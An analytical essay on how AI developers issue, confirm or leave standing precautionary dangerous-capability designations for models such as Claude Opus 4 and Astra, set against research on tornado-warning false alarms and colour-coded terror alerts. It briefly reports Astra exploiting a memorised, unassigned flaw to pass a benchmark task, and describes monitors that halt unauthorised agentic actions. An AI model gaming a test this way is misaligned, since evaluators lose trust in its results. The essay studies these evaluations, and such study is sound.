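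Under the July version, AI could also speed up research dramatically without crossing the threshold. If progress would otherwise have slowed to half its usual pace, and AI brought it back to normal, Anthropic would not count this as a doubling, because the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement and a steady trend is not a sign of that. This is reasonable for forecasting how fast AI will advance, but it makes the second test depend partly on hardware, staffing and luck. The same model could be over the threshold one year and under it another. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

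The doubt grew over the same period. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests were saturated. According to Webull, Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code added to Anthropic's products and systems, and the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as saying "we are less confident in this assessment".

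Under the 2025 rule, a further loss of confidence would have brought Anthropic closer to having to treat a model as though it had crossed the threshold, whereas under the new policy it could report the loss and leave the rating at low. In April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, gained the power to request an outside review of Risk Reports. TheZvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the Trust did not use this power for the August report and thinks it should next time.

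Anthropic similarly found that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 remained well below their capability. These findings may well be correct. But Anthropic had retired the AI R&D-4 threshold, so it no longer had to determine whether either model could replace one entry-level researcher, which it had expected models to be able to do soon.

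### Why Claude Opus 4 and not Claude Opus 4.6

The burden of safeguards does not directly explain the different treatment. Designating Claude Opus 4 meant adding new classifiers and tighter security, whereas Anthropic already had the security that AI R&D-4 required and was going to publish the affirmative case anyway. An AI R&D-4 designation might have added a burden indirectly, since Anthropic would then have needed to show that the model was below AI R&D-5, which required much stricter security. METR's point about acceleration without full automation would have made that harder to show. No published evidence shows that this influenced the decision.

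The potential harm was a more obvious concern in biology, where the next threshold, CBRN-4, covered substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic wrote that its rule-out there was also less clear than it would have liked, and most of its automated tests were saturated. It had better evidence from trials with people. In one, experts using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote laboratory protocols with an average of 6.6 critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had once considered fewer than 4.5 failures an important warning sign and had since lowered that figure to 1.8, which made the warning harder to trigger, but the result was above both figures.

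A better defence of the decision on automated research is that the evidence is more direct. Anthropic cannot watch novices try to build weapons with its models, so it relies on substitutes such as written plans, but it can watch its own researchers use a model every day. If Claude Opus 4.6 could have replaced them, the company would probably have noticed, and the model's failures on routine work are direct evidence that it could not. This evidence is weaker on what the model might do after three months of improvements to its tools, which the survey also asked about, and the result with the experimental scaffold shows how much tools can matter.

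The standard of proof still differed between the two cases. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 scored on the acceptable side of the threshold in the planning trial, but Anthropic decided that the score was too close to the threshold to rule out the danger. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored on the wrong side of most of its thresholds, but Anthropic cleared it based on staff opinion and experience. Both decisions are defensible, but the 2025 policy did not specify when opinion could outweigh failed rule-out tests, which left the choice to Anthropic.

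In this case the discretion made little immediate difference to safety, because Anthropic met the AI R&D-4 requirements anyway. A designation would have made the voluntary report mandatory under the policy. It would also have made it harder for Anthropic to retire the threshold later that month without explaining what would happen to a model already over it.

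## How a provisional designation is confirmed, lifted or left standing

Developers announced four precautionary designations between May 2025 and August 2026. Only the one for Astra has had a clear outcome, as OpenAI confirmed it after 25 days. Developers do not appear to have lifted any of the other three or published a finding that settles them.

### The Astra case

On the evening of 6 August 2026, after several days of internal testing, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it announced this the next day. Under its framework, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

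OpenAI called its evaluations preliminary but immediately began isolating its test environments, restricting Astra's access to networks and tools, and strengthening the encryption of the model's weights. It also monitored all agentic use of Astra, including during training, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new controls. It set no date for a final decision. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported a week later that the doubt was slowing Astra's release.

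Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws that a model tries to turn into working attacks, but it might have memorised the answers. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

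OpenAI's specialists also gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel to attack in a laboratory. They could supervise for safety and check the results, but not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The specialists then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke the operating system's defences within 12 hours. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

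This is much better evidence than a high score on a saturated test, because Astra did what the threshold describes. But the threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described full attacks on only two. Outside testers at Irregular saw Astra break into browsers, phones and cloud databases but not into any fully hardened target, and it solved none of their seven hardest challenges. OpenAI published those results alongside its own in the system card. OpenAI let Astra search the web and direct up to 64 subordinate agents, while Irregular gave it no access to the public internet, so both findings may well be correct. Still, a stricter reader could have kept the designation precautionary.

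The designation stopped only the internal work that failed to meet the new controls. It was separate from the two-week training pause after the Hugging Face break-in, which covered some of Astra's training even though Astra had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on 19 August that the largest planned run was on hold, and OpenAI restarted a large run, apparently the same one, on 28 August.

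On 3 September, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, and accounts that OpenAI considered risky had more types of request refused. A monitoring system could also stop the model if it seemed to be acting without authorisation. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

OpenAI could settle the question in under a month largely because specialists can safely try a software attack on the real target and see whether it works. The company also had a reason to hurry because it wanted to release the model. Biological risks cannot be tested as directly, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 the same day it designated the model, so the release did not depend on settling the question.

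### No verdict on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic said it might remove ASL-3 if Claude Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold, but it gave no date and named no test that would decide this. That September, it still described its use of ASL-3 as precautionary. It was also co-sponsoring a laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, to get better evidence than its own eight-person pilot had provided.

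In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it still had "significant uncertainty about the level of risk actually posed by Opus 4" and its more advanced models. It gave three reasons: it did not know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagreed about how important tacit knowledge is, and it had to test models on substitutes for the dangerous tasks. All three reasons already applied in May 2025, and more tests of the same kind would not have removed them.

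Meanwhile, Anthropic required ASL-3 for any model that it judged, using automated tests, to be at least as generally capable as Claude Opus 4. By February, the requirement covered Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. Anthropic reserved its expensive trials with people for weaker models, where the result could still change the level of protection. Its summary of the evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 therefore used Claude Opus 4's score from the planning trial.

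This is a sensible way to spend a testing budget if the only question is which safeguards to apply. But it leaves the original doubt unresolved, because Anthropic no longer ran the novice trial on the models most likely to show the danger.

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5 could give an attacker significant uplift. But *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could make chemical or biological weapons using Claude Mythos 5, the same model without Fable's safeguards. Both judgements can be true if the model mainly helps people with more training. Anthropic still had no firm answer about novices a year after the first designation, even though the new model was far more capable.

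Anthropic does not appear to have published a final determination on the risk from novices, which was the doubt that led it to apply ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. The nearest thing to one is a September 2026 statement about sophisticated users. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Anthropic as writing that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping such a user with dangerous biological research. The same passage describes the older safeguards as aimed mostly at novices.

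### What became of OpenAI's High label in biology

Fortune (2025) reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's executives expected some of the company's next models to reach the High level in biology. A month later, OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution. By July 2026, it was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest.

The system card for GPT-6 Astra describes the biology designation in two ways. In the summary, OpenAI wrote that it had "determined that Astra reaches" the High level. In the detailed section, it wrote that its results meant the model should be "precautionarily treated as High", and that laboratory studies of uplift might change this conclusion. The detailed results don't confirm the designation, but someone who read only the summary would think that OpenAI had confirmed it.

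| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counted three of the four tests as passes. Astra passed the tacit-knowledge test only because OpenAI counted refusals as successes, and the company thought that this test and the one on unpublished protocols might be saturated. Setting those two aside leaves one pass and one failure, which are reasonable grounds for a precaution but not for a confirmed designation. So by September 2026, "precautionary" had not been replaced by "confirmed". The word still appeared in the detailed text but no longer in the summary.

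The wording changed in cybersecurity too. OpenAI designated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February as a precaution, and in July it was "treating" GPT-5.6 Sol as High. In its August announcement about Astra, it described Sol as "assessed at" that level. Here the firmer wording probably reflects a real advance. Sol completed six of Irregular's ten long attack scenarios at least once, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex had completed none of the long scenarios that Irregular gave it. Sol's results don't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was High. OpenAI has since retired two of the tests it used for the High threshold because they were saturated.

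### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The kind of study that OpenAI said might change its mind already existed for older models. The research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. A senior author explained in a post for METR (2026) that models had begun to beat experts on written biology tests, but that it was unclear whether they could help a novice do laboratory work the novice could not otherwise do.

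The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they were fairly close to the people described in Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had no AI models.

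The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with anything from the models cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

With so few people finishing, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, the model would have to raise that to 20% or a little more for a trial of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. "No significant difference" is therefore evidence against a very large effect on completion, but little evidence against a doubling.

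The researchers got a more precise estimate by combining all five tasks in a statistical model. On a typical task, people with AI were an estimated 1.42 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of some benefit was about 85%. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants but reached it among those who attended at least 35 sessions.

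Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* fairly describes this as a positive trend without a significant advantage on the hardest measure. The researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they fixed in advance.

In computer-based work, the novices whom Zhang and colleagues tested were about four times as accurate with models as without them. In the laboratory, however, models often gave people incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the people with models became less convinced over time that the models were helping.

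This trial is the best public evidence on the 2025 designations, and it leans towards the view that they were a false alarm about novices. Claude Opus 4 had been released about a month before the trial began, and participants used models of its generation. But an attacker might work for longer than the trial's eight weeks or be more determined than a volunteer, and the interval around the trial's estimate includes a meaningful uplift. A company that had to show that the danger was unlikely could cite the trial, but would need more evidence.

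### Why an old null result does not clear a new model

If a trial showed that an older model gave novices dangerous help, a more capable successor without safeguards would almost certainly do so too. But the successor might give such help even if the older model did not, because the older model could have been just below the level of capability at which its help becomes useful.

This worry is more than theoretical because newer models may fix some of the problems people had in the Active Site trial. They may make fewer mistakes about sequences and materials. Image analysis could matter too, because 60% of the participants with models uploaded images, and Claude Opus 4 had done much worse than people at interpreting scientific figures. By February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 beat the human baseline on all four sets of laboratory-skill questions, including the one on figures.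 It scored 91% on the second long virology task, up from 72% for Claude Opus 4. These results show improvement in areas where the older models fell short, but they come from written and computer-based tests, so they don't show that novices would now succeed in a laboratory.

The trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared six months later, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. A developer that repeated the trial for each new model would probably replace the model before publishing the results.

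The trial can still serve as a baseline for judging newer models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together once they saw the results and each other's forecasts. The forecasters also predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Although this is only a forecast, it gives a rough idea of how much danger a particular laboratory result would imply.

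### Why designations persist

Slow tests partly explain why some provisional designations are left standing. In an independent review of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR observed that the company's conclusion on novel chemical and biological weapons depended mostly on labor-intensive tests. Automated tests are faster, but the older ones are saturated. A company that releases a model every few months will therefore tend to have good evidence only about models it has already replaced.

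Designating a model also weakens the reason to test it at that level again. Anthropic saved its human trials for models that might still qualify for lighter protections. OpenAI introduced three new biology tests with Astra, all for the Critical threshold, and was considering retiring two of its four tests for High. Both choices make sense when testers are scarce, because a new finding at the next threshold would change the safeguards. But if a company stops looking for evidence on the lower threshold, it will not find grounds to lift the designation.

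Nothing forces a decision either. In its announcement for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic stated what might happen if it reached a certain conclusion, but did not commit to reaching one. Once a company has built classifiers and tightened its security, keeping them costs much less than introducing them did. Lifting a designation takes staff time and a written justification, and the savings may be small.

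The people who decide probably also fear lifting safeguards too early more than keeping them too long. If a company lifts its safeguards and someone then uses the model in an attack, everyone can identify the decision and the people who signed it. If it keeps unnecessary safeguards, the harm is many small refusals and delays that are hard to add up. No published document shows that this fear kept a designation in place, but it would be surprising if it had no influence.

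Leaving a provisional designation in place isn't always a mistake, because models have improved quickly enough that a precaution adopted for a harmless model may be necessary for its successor a year later. The case for lifting a designation is stronger for small and old models. Anthropic does clear such models. In February 2026, it kept Claude Haiku 4.5 under ordinary protections, although a score of 76% on the first long virology task put the model in the middle zone. But Anthropic had never designated that model, and a company can decline to designate a model without admitting to a false alarm.

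### Expiry dates, reviews and conditions

A company could give each precautionary designation an expiry date. If Anthropic had set a 12-month limit for Claude Opus 4, the designation would have ended in May 2026, three months after the company reported that it was still significantly uncertain about the risk. Removing the safeguards then would have moved the burden of proof back to those who suspected danger, only because time had passed. Worse, a company that wanted to drop the safeguards could wait for the designation to expire without running any tests.

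It would be better for the precautionary status to expire while the safeguards stay in place. By the deadline, the company would have to confirm the designation, lift it, or publish its reasons for an extension and the tests it had run in the meantime. Automatic expiry makes more sense for individual safeguards that heavily burden users. For example, Anthropic could have set a deadline from the start for its near-total block on biology queries in Fable 5, which it later narrowed without lifting the designation.

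Scheduled reviews already exist in a weak form. In one of its regular Risk Reports, Anthropic acknowledged that it was still uncertain about Claude Opus 4. In a later one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it disclosed that its biological classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 contractors had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The danger was limited because the general public did not have this access, but the models were under ASL-3 the whole time. A review should therefore check both whether the model still needs its safeguards and whether they work.

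Reviews are weak because a company can repeat "we remain uncertain" indefinitely. To prevent this, the company would have to state in advance which results would lift or confirm the designation. Anthropic's 2025 announcement specified a conclusion but no test, while OpenAI's system card for Astra specified a type of test without saying what result was needed. A complete condition would specify both the test and the result, such as a laboratory trial of the current model in which the 95% interval for uplift stayed below 2.

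Such a condition would require a large trial. If 6.6% of people in both groups completed the core tasks, as in the Active Site control group, each group would need about 230 people for the interval to exclude a doubling, three times as many as Active Site had. Researchers could use fewer people by measuring intermediate steps that more of them complete, but success at one step is weaker evidence that someone could finish the whole process. A developer could reasonably decide that a trial this large was not worth running for every model. It should then say that it expects the designation to be permanent in practice and stop calling it provisional.

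Conditions also depend on the threshold staying the same. thezvi noted that Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report narrowed the definition for novel biological weapons to whether a model could substitute for scarce human expertise, which leaves out other ways it might help. OpenAI was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework the same month it was deciding whether Astra was Critical. If a company rewrites a threshold while a designation is in force, it should report the result under both the old and the new wording, so that readers can tell whether the evidence about the model has changed or only the definition.

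A final determination would be useful even for a model that hardly anyone still uses. If Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 had been harmless in novices' hands, the finding would barely change Anthropic's current safeguards, but it would show that the 2025 tests had raised a false alarm. Without such determinations, no one can work out how often a precautionary designation is right.

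## Whether unproven warnings wear out trust

A designation is a false alarm if the model lacked the dangerous capability, but the developer's statement can still be true. In July 2025, OpenAI could not rule out that ChatGPT agent would help novices make biological weapons, and that remains true even if the agent would have been useless to them.

A tornado warning can be checked once it expires, but a year without an attack doesn't show that designating a model as dangerous was a false alarm. The model may have been harmless, the safeguards may have worked, or no competent attacker may have tried. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model with safeguards has a 2% chance each year of being used in a visible attack. A year without such an attack lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only from 5% to 4.9%. It is therefore far from proof that the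 designation was a false alarm, as critics might claim, or that the safeguards worked, as the company might.

### How many false alarms a sound policy produces

When missing a dangerous model would be catastrophic and safeguards are a small burden, the cut-off formula can justify designating a model that is probably harmless. If a developer designates models with an average 5% chance of having the dangerous capability, about 19 in 20 will lack it, even if the developer judged every case correctly. The chance that its first ten designations are all false alarms is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. Someone who stops believing any developer with that record would therefore give up on most developers that had judged every case correctly.

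A fairer test is calibration, which compares stated probabilities with results over many cases. If a well-calibrated developer gives each of 100 models a 5% chance of being dangerous, about five should turn out to be dangerous. Unlike a count of alarms, stated probabilities can distinguish this developer from an alarmist one. If 20 designations were settled and none was confirmed, a developer that had claimed 5% each time could still be well calibrated, since this would happen 36% of the time if its estimates were right. The same result would be hard to reconcile with a claim of 20% each time, because it would then happen only about 1% of the time.

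Calibration would be hard to measure here because developers have published no probabilities and have settled only one precautionary designation, Astra's, which they confirmed. Settled cases may also be a biased sample, since companies have little reason to go back and clear old models. The cases aren't independent either, because many biology designations depend largely on whether language models can get a novice through laboratory work. If they can't, many of those designations would be false alarms, but the errors would be closer to a single mistake than to many separate ones.

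A developer could also be perfectly calibrated but uninformative if it gave every model it released a 5% chance of being dangerous, and 5% of them were. To be informative, it needs to give higher probabilities to the models that turn out to be dangerous.

### What tornado warnings show

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, and researchers have long disagreed about whether this makes people ignore them. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). With other factors held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

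This is the most worrying result in the field, because it concerns deaths and injuries rather than what people say they would do. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe anyone ignoring a warning, and areas with many false alarms may differ in ways their statistical model missed. They estimated that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by trading more missed tornadoes for fewer false alarms, or the reverse, and they did not conclude that forecasters should simply warn less. Simmons later spoke more favourably about cutting false alarms in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

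For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 residents within weeks of 17 storms or warnings and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. They estimated that a rise of ten percentage points in the false-alarm ratio lowered the odds of taking such action by about 18%.

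The residents did not seem to know how common false alarms were. Almost two-thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the actual false alarm ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. A county's ratio also did not predict its residents' ratings. If people were responding to false alarms, they did so without noticing them. Some other feature of those counties could also explain the result. Only 11% of sampled households responded, and Trainor and colleagues urged caution.

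A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect among 4,162 people surveyed in the south-eastern US. On average, respondents guessed that 39% of tornado warnings were false alarms. The actual rate in their counties averaged nearly 90%, and about 30% of them lived where no tornado warning in five years had been followed by a tornado. The actual rate did not predict whether respondents reported taking protective action, but those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report it. After a false alarm, respondents mostly reported relief and gratitude, with no significant increase in anger.

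Other surveys are just as divided. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues found in *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015) that people who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less and were less inclined to act on a hypothetical warning. But *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, a study of 419 residents of a Japanese prefecture after a storm in 2023, found that how often people thought warnings were false alarms had no significant effect on what they did, though a sample of that size could easily miss a small effect.

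Experiments avoid the problem that places differ. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024) reports a ten-season game in which 2,000 British adults could pay to protect 500 points, worth £5, against extreme weather. For nine seasons, some people received accurate forecasts and others received forecasts that produced many false alarms. About 25% of the first group's warnings were false, against 58% of the second group's. In the tenth season, all the forecasts were accurate. Among those who then received a warning, people used to accurate forecasts offered an average of 330 points for protection and people used to false alarms offered 305, a real but small cry-wolf effect.

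Together, these studies suggest that a modest loss of response is plausible and a collapse unlikely, but they are only a loose guide to AI. Families have to take shelter after a tornado warning, whereas most people don't have to do anything after a designation, because the developer takes the precautions. It matters more whether officials, customers and rival companies take the next designation seriously, which none of these studies measured. The closest equivalent to a family sheltering from a tornado may be a biologist whose harmless questions a classifier keeps blocking. The biologist is inconvenienced every week without ever seeing an attack that the precaution prevented.

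The public also cares about why an alarm was false. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable prediction that had not come true, and 35% described an unjustified warning, in some cases a lie. People's definitions did not predict whether they took shelter. Still, people are presumably more likely to see an honest error as unjustified or a lie when it comes from a developer they suspect of a commercial motive than when it comes from a weather service.

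### Whether stating a probability helps

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested the effects of false alarms and stated probabilities together. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer. Salting cost $1,000 of game money, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%. LeClerc's 2014 thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, which contains an earlier version of the experiment, reports results for 354 people. The researchers varied how readily the computer advised salting, and therefore how often it was wrong. There were 18 freezes.

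| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salting | Times it advised salting | False alarms | Freezes missed | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that people who saw the advice acted in line with it no more than people who didn't. Trust fell as false alarms rose, but by less than half a point. Compliance was poor when false alarms were most common and when they were rarest. The 40% rule produced the fewest false alarms and the most trust, yet on average people acted as though they had received no advice, possibly because the rule had missed 11 of the 18 freezes.

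Half of those who received advice also saw the probability of a freeze. They trusted the advice more, followed it more and made better decisions. With the 20% rule, stating the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20. Switching to the 30% rule, which cut false alarms, made no significant difference. Similarly, *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* reports two experiments in which warnings with probabilities earned more trust than the standard US warning, which only outlines an area on a map.

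This is encouraging for developers willing to state a number, but LeClerc also found a drawback in related experiments. When the chance of a freeze was about 17% to 23%, people who saw the probability salted less than people who saw only a temperature forecast, even though salting was the better choice. They apparently took a low probability to mean that they didn't need to act. A developer that announced a 5% chance of a dangerous capability might get the same reaction. Readers would have to understand how large the loss could be before 5% seemed worth acting on. The experiment also tested false-alarm rates only up to 68%, far below the 95% that a sound AI policy might produce.

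### A warning stuck on yellow

In March 2002, the US government introduced a five-colour terrorism threat scale, from green for low to red for severe. The national level never dropped below yellow, the middle colour. Defense Media Network's *A New Code* reports that criticism began almost immediately, and according to Lawfare, late-night comedians soon made the scale a running joke.

A task force reviewed the colour-coded terror alert system in 2009. It found indifference to the scale at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst, as quoted in Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow*. Its members split evenly over whether to abandon the colours. They suggested lowering the normal level one step, to blue. They also advised aiming alerts at particular regions, according to Security Debrief. The government decided to drop the scale in January 2011, Thomas and Ryan reported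 in *DHS to Scrap Color Code Terror Alerts by April* (2011).

The task force's judgement is weaker evidence than an experiment, since the alerts were also vague and gave citizens little to do. But AI labels resemble the alerts in a worrying way. By July 2026, OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models, even the cheapest, as High in biology, so people could no longer use the label to tell which of them to worry about. The label may still have been correct. Unlike the colours, it also triggers particular safeguards, which work whether or not the public pays attention. It can therefore remain useful to the company even if it never changes and no longer informs the public.

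The replacement system gave every alert an expiry date, as Sacramento Ready's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)* explains. It also set a much higher threshold for issuing one, and the government issued no alerts under it for more than four years. In December 2015, the government added a milder notice, the bulletin, and then issued one after another for years. Officials had to reissue the warning when it expired, but it still became nearly permanent.

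### GPT-2 and the memory of a false alarm

The best-known example of crying wolf in AI predates all the safety frameworks. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, and withheld the full version because it was concerned about malicious uses such as fake news, impersonation and spam. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

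Many researchers thought OpenAI's caution in withholding GPT-2 was absurd. Anima Anandkumar, then at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while making its work harder to reproduce. Two graduate students built a comparable model and published it in August, before OpenAI had released its own, so withholding GPT-2 delayed public access to such a model by a few months at most.

Whether GPT-2 was a false alarm depends on which warning is being judged. Headlines called the model too dangerous to release, but OpenAI had said it was not sure that withholding the full model was right, and had called the decision an experiment in how to publish such work. The absence of misuse before November was weak evidence, since few people had the full model. The following years provided better evidence, because anyone could download it and no great harm followed. The fear was therefore probably exaggerated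 for GPT-2, although later models made cheap, convincing text an ordinary tool of fraud. Sceptics could cite the episode whenever a company announced a dangerous model, but nobody measured how much trust OpenAI lost.

News coverage of the first precautionary designations also dropped their qualifications. OpenAI wrote that it lacked definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune's headline said OpenAI had warned that the agent could aid bioweapon development. Readers who remember the headline will expect proof of a claim OpenAI never made, and may consider the warning a false alarm if none appears. OpenAI is also partly to blame, because it blurred the same distinction in its own summary of Astra's biology designation.

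### Marketing, regulation and Claude Mythos Preview

A more hostile explanation is that these warnings are advertisements. Warning that a model might help hackers implies that the model is powerful, and it also makes the company look responsible. A related charge is that companies spread fear to obtain rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported a California law that spared firms with annual revenue below $500 million. That is a good answer about start-ups, but such rules could still favour Anthropic over other large developers.

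Companies also have reasons not to designate a model as dangerous, since doing so can annoy customers and delay releases. A warning can be true even if the company profits from it. Suspicion of the company's motives is a reason to look for outside evidence, and Claude Mythos Preview is the model with the most such evidence.

Anthropic announced that model in April 2026 and described it as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. Anthropic said that the model had these abilities, not just that it couldn't rule them out, so the case can test whether Anthropic exaggerates but not how often the risks it can't rule out turn out to be real.

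Sceptics responded quickly to the announcement. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted one who said it "smells overhyped" and objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model. Marcus added that an AI system can cause harm without human-level general intelligence. Others pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on several tests and had been released without catastrophe. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin responded to complaints that his explainer video had been alarmist, and put the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at 50%.

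Some independent evidence was available early. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model was more capable than earlier ones and had improved significantly on simulated multi-step attacks. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of the ability to exploit flaws, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

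Epoch AI also explained why reasonable people had seen no difference between the two models. Some of the published scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so even the stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners could not score much higher than GPT-5.5 on them.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false positives. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was notably better at finding flaws than earlier tools. Epoch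 AI thought the model's main advantages in this area were probably fewer false positives and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

Anthropic was right about one half of its claim but had not clearly established the other, so neither "hype" nor "complete vindication" describes the record well. The timing was also bad for trust, because Epoch AI published its review nine weeks after the announcement, when many people had already formed opinions based on scores from the wrong version of the model.

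### What is known about public reactions

No published survey or experiment appears to have tested whether people trust an AI developer less after it repeatedly designates models as dangerous without proof. The nearest research concerns warnings about AI in general. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that respondents supported six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, but that messages asking them to worry because of others' warnings did not make a plausible case. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) similarly found little strong evidence that years of prominent warnings had done much to rouse the public.

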